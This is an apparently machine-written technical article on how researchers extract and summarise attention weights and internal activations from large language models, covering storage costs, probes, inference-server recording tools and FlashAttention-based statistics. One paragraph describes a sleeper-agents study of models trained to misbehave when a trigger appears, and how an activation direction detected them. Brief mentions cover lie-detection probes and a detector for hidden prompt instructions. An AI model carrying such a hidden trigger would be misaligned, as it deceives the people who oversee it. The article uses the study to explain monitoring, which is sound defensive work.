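# How attention weights and internal activations are extracted from large language models and summarised

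## What can be read out of a transformer, and why must it be summarised?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all of today's models are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer computes a huge number of intermediate values as it processes a text, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can copy those values out. Researchers use them, for example, to flag answers that a model may have made up or to work out how it arrived at an answer. Very few researchers keep every value. Most average the values, keep only a few layers, or reduce a whole text to one vector, and that choice affects what they can conclude.

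### From tokens to a prediction

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. From then on it maintains one running vector per token position, the residual stream. A stack of layers updates this vector. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts compute something from the residual stream and add the result back to it. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

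$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{\ell}.$$

After the last layer, a learned matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of describing a transformer. It treats the residual stream as a communication channel, which all layers use to communicate but which does no processing itself. The final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers added. A researcher can therefore split the score of a predicted token into one term per component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) does. The equation above leaves out a normalisation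 step before each part. Elhage and colleagues show that most of that step folds into the neighbouring matrices, except for a rescaling that varies from token to token.

### What an attention head computes

The attention part of a layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head has learned matrices that turn the residual stream at every position into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To update position $i$, the head compares that position's query with the keys of the positions available to it. The attention weight that query position $i$ gives to key position $j$ is

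$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad j \le i,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, a rule that bars every position from using later tokens. All weights lie between 0 and 1, and the weights at one query position sum to 1. Say the third token of a text compares its query with the three available keys and gets scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Its attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

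The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions and passes the mixture through an output matrix:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

This vector $o_i$ is the head output, which the head adds to the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what gets copied. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable. A record of attention weights therefore shows only where information comes from, which is one source of a long dispute over what the weights mean.

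Textbooks usually describe the last step differently, as joining the mixtures from all heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large learned output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's mixture by its block, and adding the results. In both descriptions, a learned matrix determines how much each head contributes and in which direction. The model never takes a plain average of its heads' attention weights, although researchers often do.

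Heads in different layers also build on one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how small transformers use two heads to predict C as the next token in the text A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, a later head, known as an induction head, uses that information to find the position of C and copies C forward. A recording of only the induction head would show high attention weight on C but not the earlier step that explains it.

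Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 family, lists 64 attention heads but only 8 sets of keys and values for the version with 70 billion parameters. Each head still has its own queries, so each layer has 64 separate patterns of attention weights.

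### What there is to record

That 70-billion-parameter model makes a convenient example because its dimensions are public and its size is middling. It has 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. The queries and keys have length 128. Now give it a text of 100,000 tokens, roughly a long novel. This is a realistic input, since *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for the 3.1 release. At 2 bytes a number, a complete recording of one pass through the text comes to this:

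| Item | Axes | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | layer, position, dimension | 80 × 100,000 × 8,192 | 131 GB |
| Queries | layer, head, position, dimension | 80 × 64 × 100,000 × 128 | 131 GB |
| Keys and values, together | the same, for 8 shared sets | 2 × 80 × 8 × 100,000 × 128 | 33 GB |
| Attention weights | layer, head, query position, key position | 80 × 64 × 100,000 × 100,000 | 102 TB |
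| Head outputs | layer, head, position, dimension | 80 × 64 × 100,000 × 8,192 | 8.4 TB |
| MLP neurons | layer, position, neuron | 80 × 100,000 × 28,672 | 459 GB |

The attention weights take up far more space than everything else in the table because their number grows with the square of the text's length, while the rest grows in proportion to it. For this model, the full attention record overtakes the residual stream at only 128 tokens, a longish paragraph, and is about 780 times larger by 100,000 tokens. The causal mask makes almost half of the weights zero, but a format that omits these zeros would still need about 51 TB for one text. The full record for the 405-billion-parameter model in the same family, which has 126 layers and 128 heads, would take about 323 TB.

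Attention weights pose problems besides disk space. Fast attention software never writes them to memory, and there are too many for anyone to look through. At one pixel per weight, the map of a single head would fill about 1,200 4K screens, and the model has 5,120 heads. The residual stream is smaller, but at 131 GB it is still nearly the size of the model itself (70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each make 140 GB), and a study of a thousand such texts would need 131 TB.

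### The axes of reduction

So researchers shorten one or more of the five axes, either by picking entries or by pooling them, that is, reducing many values to one, such as their mean.

Averaging over all heads and layers turns 5,120 attention matrices into one, but at this length that matrix still takes 20 GB. Keeping fewer query positions reduces storage far more. The last token's attention, in every head of every layer, takes only about 1 GB. The last position is a reasonable one to keep because the model's next prediction is computed from it. However, earlier positions may already have gathered and combined information, as in the A B C example, and this record leaves out their attention.

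Averaging attention weights over key positions is uninformative. The weights at query position $i$ sum to 1, so their mean over the available keys is always $1/i$, however the head distributes them. Useful summaries over keys include the largest weight, a measure of how spread out the weights are, and the share that goes to a chosen stretch of text.

The fifth axis is the vector dimension. Picking individual entries makes little sense for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get a model that behaves identically. A researcher who wants a few meaningful numbers therefore has to look for directions in the space. Attention weights and MLP neurons are different, because the architecture gives their individual entries distinct roles.

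The order of successive reductions also matters. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its weight on a name and 0.1 on a date, and a second head does the reverse. Averaging the heads first gives a largest weight of 0.5, while taking each head's largest weight first gives an average of 0.9. Both results could be called "mean maximum attention", so readers of a paper that reports one need to know which order was used.

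The most compressed summary is a single vector per text, made by averaging one layer's activations over all tokens. It takes 16 kilobytes, an eight-millionth of the size of the residual-stream record. Elhage and colleagues, who built visual tools partly to avoid this kind of compression, call it "very limiting" to understand a network through summary statistics. Their criticism is fair, though at 100,000 tokens the visualisations need summarising too.

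### Three tools

Three techniques recur whenever researchers build such summaries or check them.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the vectors computed inside the model) while the model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is an activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction such as "this statement is false". In effect, it reduces an activation of 8,192 numbers to one number. If the probe predicts a property well on texts it has not seen, the activation contains information about that property.

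In an ablation, researchers remove or overwrite a component's output while the model runs and measure what changes. They may substitute zeros, the component's average output, or its output on a different text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text. A large effect may then reflect this disruption more than the component's role. Small effects are also ambiguous because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

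A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. It approximates an activation $h$ as $Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Each column of $D$ is called a feature, and many features match a concept that people recognise. Barez and colleagues report that one popular design commonly uses 32 to 150 active features per activation, so a researcher can store perhaps a hundred numbers and their labels instead of 8,192 numbers. The rebuilt vector is approximate, and Ferrando and colleagues cite measurements in which the error was 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

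### Predicting and explaining

Some summaries are meant to predict something about the text or the model's behaviour, and these have to work on new cases. Others are meant to explain the computation by identifying what the output depends on. These have to be tested by intervention, since changing a quantity the output depends on should change the output. A summary can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

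Attention weights and activations are often useful for predicting a model's behaviour even when they don't explain it. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) uses features of the attention weights to locate invented passages in a model's answer, and such a detector is useful whether or not those weights caused the invention. Barez and colleagues cite a starker example, a 2024 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team took the average last-token activation for prompts in which the assistant answers yes to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?", and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers no. The resulting direction separated triggered from normal prompts with a score above 99 per cent, on a measure where guessing scores 50. It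 can therefore serve as an alarm, although it doesn't explain how the trigger works.

An internal direction that predicts a model's behaviour does not necessarily explain it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with a known quirk of human gamblers, who take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, that separated "still open" from "settled". It also worked on prompts that were not used to compute it. A stronger reading went with wagers about 84 Swiss francs higher, but the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the type of prompt. They then added the direction to the residual stream while the model answered 648 prompts. The median change in both wagers and risk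 ratings was zero at every strength, and pushing the opposite way did not reverse the small shifts in the average wager. The direction therefore does not explain the model's bets, although the model may still use the information by another route, since they tested only one direction in one layer, added at one token position.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in cases where the model answered wrongly. In one setting, a probe on the last layer's residual stream recovered the right answer 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. The information had reached the last layer but did not determine the output.

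*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. It probed the activations at the objects' positions and also swapped them for activations from other images. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately, but swapping the activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although probes found little trace of the count there. A researcher who chose layers by probe accuracy would therefore have kept the last layer and discarded the middle layers, where swaps could still change the answer. These were vision models, and language models may differ in the details.

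## How are activations collected from a very large model?

To probe a model, a researcher first needs a copy of its activations. A few lines of code can collect these from a small model, but on a model with a trillion parameters the same code can be far too slow, or can save vectors without recording which token each belongs to.

### A hook on a small model

Most researchers run models in PyTorch, a Python library that represents a network as a tree of modules. Each layer is a module that contains further modules for attention and the MLP. To collect activations, researchers attach a function called a hook to one of these modules. Whenever the module runs, PyTorch passes the module's output to the hook, which copies it to main memory.

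*nnsight*, a library that Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this even simpler by letting the researcher write code as if the internal value were already available. An example in its documentation runs GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves the output of a middle layer. The result is a 1 × 10 × 768 array, representing one text, ten tokens, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, with one row per token. The researcher can also overwrite a layer's output in the same way. Replacing it with zeros, for instance, is an ablation.

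PyTorch's own hooks can capture a module's inputs and outputs but not values that exist only partway through it, as Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. TransformerLens, a popular research library, makes such values accessible by using its own version of the transformer with hooks built in, but this version is slower.

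### Why the hook breaks on an inference server

Very large models need an inference server, a program that spreads a model over several GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) and handles many requests at once. vLLM and SGLang are two leading open-source servers. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a February 2026 account by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains how the company recorded activations from a trillion-parameter model. It describes four optimisations in such servers that interfere with hooks.

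With continuous batching, the server merges requests as they arrive and lays their tokens end to end in one long array. If three texts of 300, 20 and 1,000 tokens share a pass, the hook receives 1,320 rows. Row 310 is the tenth token of the second text, but the array doesn't mark which text a row belongs to, and averaging all the rows would blend three unrelated texts. The recording code has to use the server's own records to find where each request starts.

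Chunked prefill splits long prompts into pieces to limit memory use. If a chunk holds 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token document goes through the model in three passes and the hook fires three times. Row numbers restart in each pass, so the recording code must add the chunk's offset to get a token's true position. The activations are still correct because later chunks can attend to the stored keys and values of earlier chunks.

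Tensor parallelism can cause incorrect activations to be saved. It divides the weight matrices among several GPUs, eight in Goodfire's case. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs then combine their results. A hook that runs before this step saves incomplete vectors, which are easy to overlook because they can have the same shape as complete ones. A hook that runs after it on every GPU saves eight identical copies, which only wastes space.

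CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations, which the server replays without returning to Python at each step. An ordinary hook is Python code, so it does not run during a replay, and a server that needs it must use slower execution. Yu and colleagues measured this slowdown on a model with 1.7 billion parameters by replacing their own capture method with Python-style callbacks. The overhead rose from 1.4 to 21.6 per cent in prefill, where the model processes a given text all at once, and from 5.1 to 63.7 per cent in decode, where it generates new tokens one at a time. Nearly all of the extra time came from slower computation rather than from moving data.

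Researchers can often avoid recording activations during decode. They can let the model write its answers at full speed, keep only the text, and record the activations in a later prefill pass. Because of the causal mask, each token's activations are the same during decode and prefill, apart from rounding. This method doesn't work for monitoring a model while it answers.

### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

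Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By its estimate, a model of this size needs billions of tokens of training data, whereas tens of millions are enough for smaller models. Its engineers modified SGLang to record the residual stream after a single layer, in prefill only. That let them do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode. The recording works like this:

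1. The eight GPUs compute the layer and merge their partial results. The software captures the residual stream just after the MLP's output has joined it. Each vector is complete at this point, so the engineers needed no code to assemble it from eight pieces.
2. The GPU copies the vectors into a staging buffer, a stretch of its own memory that the engineers set aside in advance. This is quick because the data never leaves the GPU, and the model can carry on.
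3. The software adds a small record to a queue in the CPU's memory. The record holds a reference to the staged vectors, details of the tokens they came from, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
4. A separate thread, which runs alongside the model, waits for the signal and moves the vectors to the CPU. They go into "pinned" memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can transfer data to it faster and in the background.
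5. Another thread splits the batch back into separate texts and uses the chunk offsets to restore each token's position. It labels each text's activations with an identifier, then compresses them and writes them to disk.

One node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second while recording activations. At that rate, 3 billion tokens (roughly half of English Wikipedia) take about 60 hours on one node and six hours on ten. Goodfire estimates that a more naive method would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations filled about 33 TB, or 11 kilobytes per token.

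These figures are for one layer. Kimi K2.5, a later model of about the same size, has 61 layers (LMSYS, 2026). Saving activations from all 61 at Goodfire's rate would take about 2,000 TB of storage, and each node would have to write 9.4 GB to disk every second instead of 154 MB, or slow down. Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers.

### Ready-made tools

Few research groups want to modify an inference server themselves. *vLLM-Lens*, developed by Alan Cooney at the UK AI Security Institute, is a plugin that adds recording to vLLM. It captures the residual stream at whichever layers the user requests, and can also add vectors to it. The plugin uses vLLM's list of request boundaries to find the rows that belong to each request. When several GPUs hold identical copies of the activations, it records on only one of them.

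vLLM-Lens's developers timed it on OPT-30B, an older Meta model with 30 billion parameters. Each tool generated 1,000 answers on a single GPU while extracting one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20 per cent slower than plain vLLM without recording. Most of the advantage therefore comes from vLLM, which the developers say is roughly ten times as fast as Transformers.

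The developers ran every test on Isambard, the computing cluster where they had tuned vLLM-Lens, and they acknowledge that this may favour their tool. They also expect the test to understate its advantage in realistic audits, where a researcher applies different operations to different texts in one batch. The comparison with nnsight is the most outdated. nnsight's vLLM version, then at 0.6.3, was 10.6 times slower than vLLM-Lens. In a later provisional test, unreleased nnsight code matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. By November 2026 nnsight had reached version 0.8.4.

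vLLM-Lens also works at the scale of Goodfire's model. On four nodes with four GPUs each, it took under four and a half minutes to run Kimi K2.5 on 371 samples and score them with three lie-detection probes. A researcher without such hardware can send nnsight code to NDIF, a remote service. *NNsight and NDIF* describes how the service runs the code on every GPU that holds part of a model, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and returns the collected results.

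vLLM has had a recording feature of its own since version 0.18. It builds on speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a route for passing them along. As Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the feature installs a dummy draft model that computes nothing and simply puts what it receives into a cache. vLLM then saves the cache to disk. It manages this cache in the same way as its stored keys and values, which keeps each activation matched to its token.

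vLLM's extraction feature saves only "hidden states", meaning the residual stream at chosen layers. Even these can take up a lot of space. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that saving four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens. According to vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, users must switch off chunked prefill. The documentation also states that the last layer's saved output has not gone through the model's final normalisation, so a researcher must apply that step before turning the output into token scores.

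Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib to capture more than the residual stream. The user inserts a capture point between any two steps of the model's PyTorch code. The capture is a GPU operation, so it becomes part of the CUDA graph and doesn't interrupt a replay. The data then moves, much as in Goodfire's system, through a buffer on the GPU to a background thread on the CPU. If a model runs on several GPUs, each GPU tags and saves its own part of the data, and the user joins the parts later.

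In tests on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with seven capture points in every layer, DMI-Lib added 3.6 per cent overhead on average, compared with 46.9 per cent for PyTorch hooks and 62.3 per cent for nnsight. Capture points can also change the computation slightly. Servers often fuse several operations into one and keep the intermediate values at high precision, but a capture point makes the GPU write such a value out, which may round it. In a check on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, most capture points left the output identical to the last bit, but those on queries and keys changed it at 16-bit precision.

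| Tool | What it can capture | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| nnsight | Any module's output, and many values inside modules; can also overwrite them | Slower than plain vLLM in published tests |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream at chosen layers; can also add vectors to it | Other capture points require changes to its source code |
| vLLM's own feature | Residual stream at chosen layers | Read-only; no chunked prefill |
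| DMI-Lib | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, MLP activations, token scores | Research preview for a few model families |

ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, counts 37 arrays per request from vLLM's feature on a 4-billion-parameter model and about 438 per pass from DMI-Lib, which collects 13 times as much data per token. It also lists coverage of generated tokens, not just the prompt, as an advantage of DMI-Lib, but vLLM has since added an option for this. Neither tool captures attention weights when the server uses fast attention software.

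ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that DMI-Lib also has 15 to 17 times less overhead than vLLM's feature for batches of 16 or 32 texts. At 32, DMI-Lib slowed prefill by 2.7 per cent and vLLM's feature slowed it by 41.7 per cent. With one text at a time, the slowdowns were much closer, at 14.0 and 20.4 per cent. The test left out the time needed to save the data permanently, which matters more for DMI-Lib because it records 13 times as much.

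### Speed against choice

Researchers who only need the residual stream of a trillion-parameter model can already use vLLM-Lens. Those who want individual heads or MLP neurons at that scale will probably have to write some code. The DMI project's code page lists support for the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families, and SGLang support is planned.

All the data has to cross the connection between GPU and CPU, so better software cannot remove every limit. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded this connection by capturing data at 325 points during prefill, including some for attention weights, which they obtained with slower attention software. The overhead reached 575 to 726 per cent, so a job that normally takes an hour would take seven or eight hours. Larger buffers delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it.

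DMI-Lib can instead skip some requests when the buffer fills up, which in one test cut the overhead from 692 to 56 per cent. However, this leaves non-random gaps in the record. For example, one built-in rule drops the newest requests first, so texts that arrive at busy times are more likely to be missing. Researchers could be misled if they treat such a record as a fair sample of what users asked.

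### Storing or computing on the fly

A pipeline can instead reduce activations to something smaller, such as probe scores, as soon as the model computes them, which avoids moving and storing them all. For Goodfire's 3 billion tokens, one 4-byte score per token would take 12 GB instead of 33 TB. This suits monitoring, where the probe already exists and nobody needs the full vectors again.

Storing activations is useful when researchers will use them many times or don't yet know what they are looking for. Yu and colleagues trained smaller models of 9, 18 and 24 layers to imitate a larger one, partly by matching its activations. Because they had saved those activations, they didn't need to run the large model again for each small one. Schmitt-Ulms describes two ways to train a draft model for speculative decoding. One saves the activations for a whole dataset first, and the other generates them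 during training and ideally never writes them to disk.

### What a partial record can still answer

A researcher who has saved the residual stream after layer 20 for every token of a text can feed those vectors into layer 21 and recompute everything from there on, including the attention weights. This works because the later layers need no other input. The saved vectors don't show what each head or MLP in the earlier layers contributed, because each vector is the sum of those contributions. The researcher also can't use them to test the effect of ablating a head in layer 5, because that requires running the model from layer 5 onwards.

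If the researcher saved only the last token's vector, even the later layers can't be recomputed, because the heads in layer 21 need keys and values from all the earlier positions, which the file doesn't contain.

A mean over all tokens loses more, though it does keep one useful property. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, and a text of $n$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$,

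$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(w \cdot h_t + b\right) = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right) + b.$$

A linear probe's average score over a text equals its score on the text's average activation vector, so a researcher who stores only that vector can compute the average score for any linear probe, including one trained later. The researcher cannot recover the highest token score or its position. For example, a text in which one token scores 10 and 99 tokens score 0 has the same average score as a text in which all 100 tokens score 0.1.

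Researchers can guard against most of these losses by keeping the tokens. At 4 bytes each, the token IDs for Goodfire's whole dataset take 12 GB, and vLLM's feature saves them with the activations by default. Anyone with the same model can then run the texts again and record something else, although at Goodfire's scale each new run takes about 480 GPU-hours (80 GPUs for six hours). It also helps to note which software made the original recording. Schmitt-Ulms warns that activations from Transformers and vLLM differ slightly, which can cause bugs.

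## How are attention weights recovered when the model never stores them?

The recording tools described above copy values out of a GPU's memory, but most inference servers never put the attention weights there. vLLM and SGLang use FlashAttention-style software by default, as Blum, Silberstein and David explain in *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper on a serving system for interpretability tools. FlashAttention computes the same head outputs as the standard formula without storing the weights. A researcher can recover the weights by running standard attention instead, by recomputing selected rows from saved queries and keys, or by making a second pass over the scores in blocks.

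### How FlashAttention avoids the matrix

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) exploits the difference in speed between two kinds of GPU memory. On NVIDIA's A100, the main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and moves 1.5 to 2 TB a second. Each of the chip's 108 processing units also has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast. Standard attention writes every score to the slower main memory, reads the scores back to turn them into weights, writes out the weights, and reads those again to mix the value vectors.

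FlashAttention loads queries, keys and values in blocks small enough for on-chip memory, and discards each block of scores after using it. In a test on GPT-2 medium with 1,024-token texts, this reduced the data moved to and from main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 GB. The running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the GPU did 13 per cent more arithmetic.

The difficulty is that each weight is a fraction whose denominator sums over all available keys, so no weight is final until the last block. FlashAttention deals with this by using a running softmax. Let $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ be the score between query position $i$ and key position $j$. For each query position, the software keeps the largest score so far, $m$, a running denominator, $\ell$, and a running mixture of value vectors, $u$. A new block $J$ of keys updates them as follows:

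$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_{j \in J} s_{ij}\right)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j \in J} e^{s_{ij}-m'}, \qquad u' = e^{m-m'}u + \sum_{j \in J} e^{s_{ij}-m'} v_j.$$

Subtracting the maximum stops the exponentials from overflowing, and the factor $e^{m-m'}$ rescales the old totals when the maximum changes. After the last block, $u/\ell$ equals the mixture that standard attention would produce, apart from rounding.

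Suppose a token's scores are 1 and 0 in the first block and 3 and 2 in the second. After the first block, the maximum is $m = 1$ and the denominator is $\ell = 1 + e^{-1} \approx 1.37$. The second block raises the maximum to 3, so the old denominator shrinks to $1.37 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.19$. The second block's own scores add 1.37, for a total of 1.55.

The software also saves one number per head and query position, the log-sum-exp $l_i = m + \log \ell$, which is 3.44 in this example. Training requires the weights a second time, and *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) uses $l_i$ to recompute them instead of reading them from memory. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a text of 100,000 tokens, the log-sum-exps take about 2 GB in total, while the weights would take 102 TB.

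### Running standard attention anyway

The simplest option is to switch FlashAttention off. In Hugging Face Transformers, the `output_attentions` setting then returns every weight. This works well for short texts, but long ones can need too much memory. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights for one layer with 32 heads take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. At 64,000 tokens they take up 256 GB, more than the 141 GB on an NVIDIA H200.

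Software can also process a few queries at a time and discard their weights before moving on. In *StreamKL*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this while comparing pairs of attention patterns, but found no good chunk size because small chunks left the GPU partly idle and large ones exceeded the available memory.

It often helps to use standard attention only where it is needed. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, uses standard attention in the layers that connect text to images and FlashAttention in the others.

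Standard attention can make summaries less accurate because it usually rounds each weight to 16 bits before the weights are summed. Volodichev's team computed the same summaries block by block at higher precision, with average errors roughly 700 to 29,000 times smaller. The rounding hardly changed how the heads ranked, though, so it matters mostly to researchers who need exact values.

### Recomputing selected rows

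A researcher can recompute the attention from one query position using only that position's query and the keys up to that position. The scores are the dot products of the query with each key, and a softmax turns them into weights. The software must save the query and keys after the rotary embedding, which rotates them according to their positions, or the recomputed scores will ignore word order. The softmax must also cover every key available to the head. If it covers only a chosen passage, the weights sum to 1 within that passage and are too large.

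*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that recomputes attention in this way for models running on vLLM. A configuration file lists the heads to read. The example for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 heads in 13 layers and specifies only the last token's query. As the model runs, a "worker" saves the queries and keys for the listed heads. An "analyzer" then recomputes their attention weights and reduces them to a score.

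Version 1, from November 2026, includes the copying in the server's CUDA graphs by default, as DMI-Lib does. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown during decode as small but warn that capturing too many values can make a server impractical. Researchers also have to choose the heads beforehand with other software.

The last token is a common choice because many applications need a score before the model answers. Attention Tracker, which detects malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, uses the last token in the plugin. AttnLink-U reads a single head at the position where the answer will start. It ranks database columns by the attention they receive to find those needed to answer a question.

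If the researcher wants only one row of attention weights, it is better to compute it immediately and discard the keys. At 100,000 tokens, the keys from all layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama take 16 GB, but the last token's weights take only 1 GB. For more than about 16 query positions, saving the keys takes less space than saving the weights, and it also lets the researcher choose other heads later. Queries and keys for every position take 147 GB, about 700 times less than the full weights.

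*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) used vLLM Hook to save queries and keys at every position. Its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, ran on two GPUs that each held half of the heads. Each GPU saved its half, and the researchers joined the two halves afterwards.

Compilers can delete the recording code, because they remove operations that don't affect a model's output. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which describes a speech-translation system, prevents this by having the recording code return a zero, which the model adds to the attention output. The result stays the same, but the compiler has to keep the code. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a study of robot control, instead saves the vectors that enter an attention layer and uses them to recompute a single head's attention from the robot's planned actions to patches of a camera image. This is fast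 enough for real-time use.

### A second pass in blocks

Some summaries need every row, and saving every row is what researchers are trying to avoid. The log-sum-exp solves this problem. Since $l_i$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{l_i}} = \exp(s_{ij} - l_i).$$

In the example above, the score of 3 gives a weight of $\exp(3 - 3.44) \approx 0.64$, and the scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Once $l_i$ is known, each weight depends only on its own score. Software can therefore reprocess the queries and keys in blocks, computing each block's final weights, adding them to running totals and then discarding the weights.

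One such total is the column sum, the attention that a key position receives from all the positions that can read it:

$$c_j = \sum_{i \ge j} \exp(s_{ij} - l_i).$$

This takes one number per token and head. A segment sum adds up the weights that one query position gives to a chosen stretch of text, such as the prompt. Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its attention. Its usual formula simplifies because $\log a_{ij} = s_{ij} - l_i$ and the weights sum to 1:

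$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \log a_{ij} = l_i - \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} s_{ij}.$$

So the software only needs to accumulate the weighted mean of the scores. In the example that mean is 2.49, so the entropy is $3.44 - 2.49 = 0.95$, compared with 1.39 for an even spread over four keys.

Volodichev and colleagues show that many of these summaries don't need a second pass. Segment sums and entropy can use the same running correction as the softmax denominator, so the software can compute them alongside the head output. Column sums can't be computed this way because they add weights from different rows, and each row's denominator is unknown until that row's last block is processed.

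| Summary | Formula | When it can be computed |
|---|---|---|
| Segment sum | sum of $\exp(s_{ij} - l_i)$ over the segment | First pass |
| Entropy | $l_i - \sum_j a_{ij}s_{ij}$ | First pass |
| Largest weight in a row | $1/\ell$ at the end of the row | First pass |
| Weight on a known position | $\exp(s_{ij} - l_i)$ | A few extra scores afterwards |
| Column sum | $\sum_i \exp(s_{ij} - l_i)$ | Second pass |
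| Number of weights above a threshold | count of $\exp(s_{ij} - l_i) > \theta$ | Second pass |

The extra work is modest when the examined text is short. Volodichev's team computed the attention summaries behind five published hallucination detectors for every head of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. This slowed a pass through the model by 16 per cent at 2,000 tokens and 1.4 per cent at 35,000. The output took up 22.5 KB per token of the answer, or five 4-byte numbers for each of the model's 1,152 heads. On one input of about 7,200 tokens, their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MB, compared with 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GB for standard attention.

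These low figures depend on using only the answer's tokens as query positions. When the answer made up half of the text, a configuration with the second pass made an attention layer 53 to 87 per cent slower. The slowdown can still be worthwhile. Classifiers trained to spot unsupported answers did better with features from column sums than with seven attention features that need less computation, in all 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four sizes of Qwen3. However, the column-sum features also gave the classifier 64 inputs instead of seven and covered every head. The software doesn't yet work token by token during decode.

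*Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes how to find column sums without computing the scores twice. The method normalises each block of weights separately, keeps the blocks for one group of queries, and rescales them once the full denominator is known. This needs more memory than a second pass, but only for one group of queries at a time.

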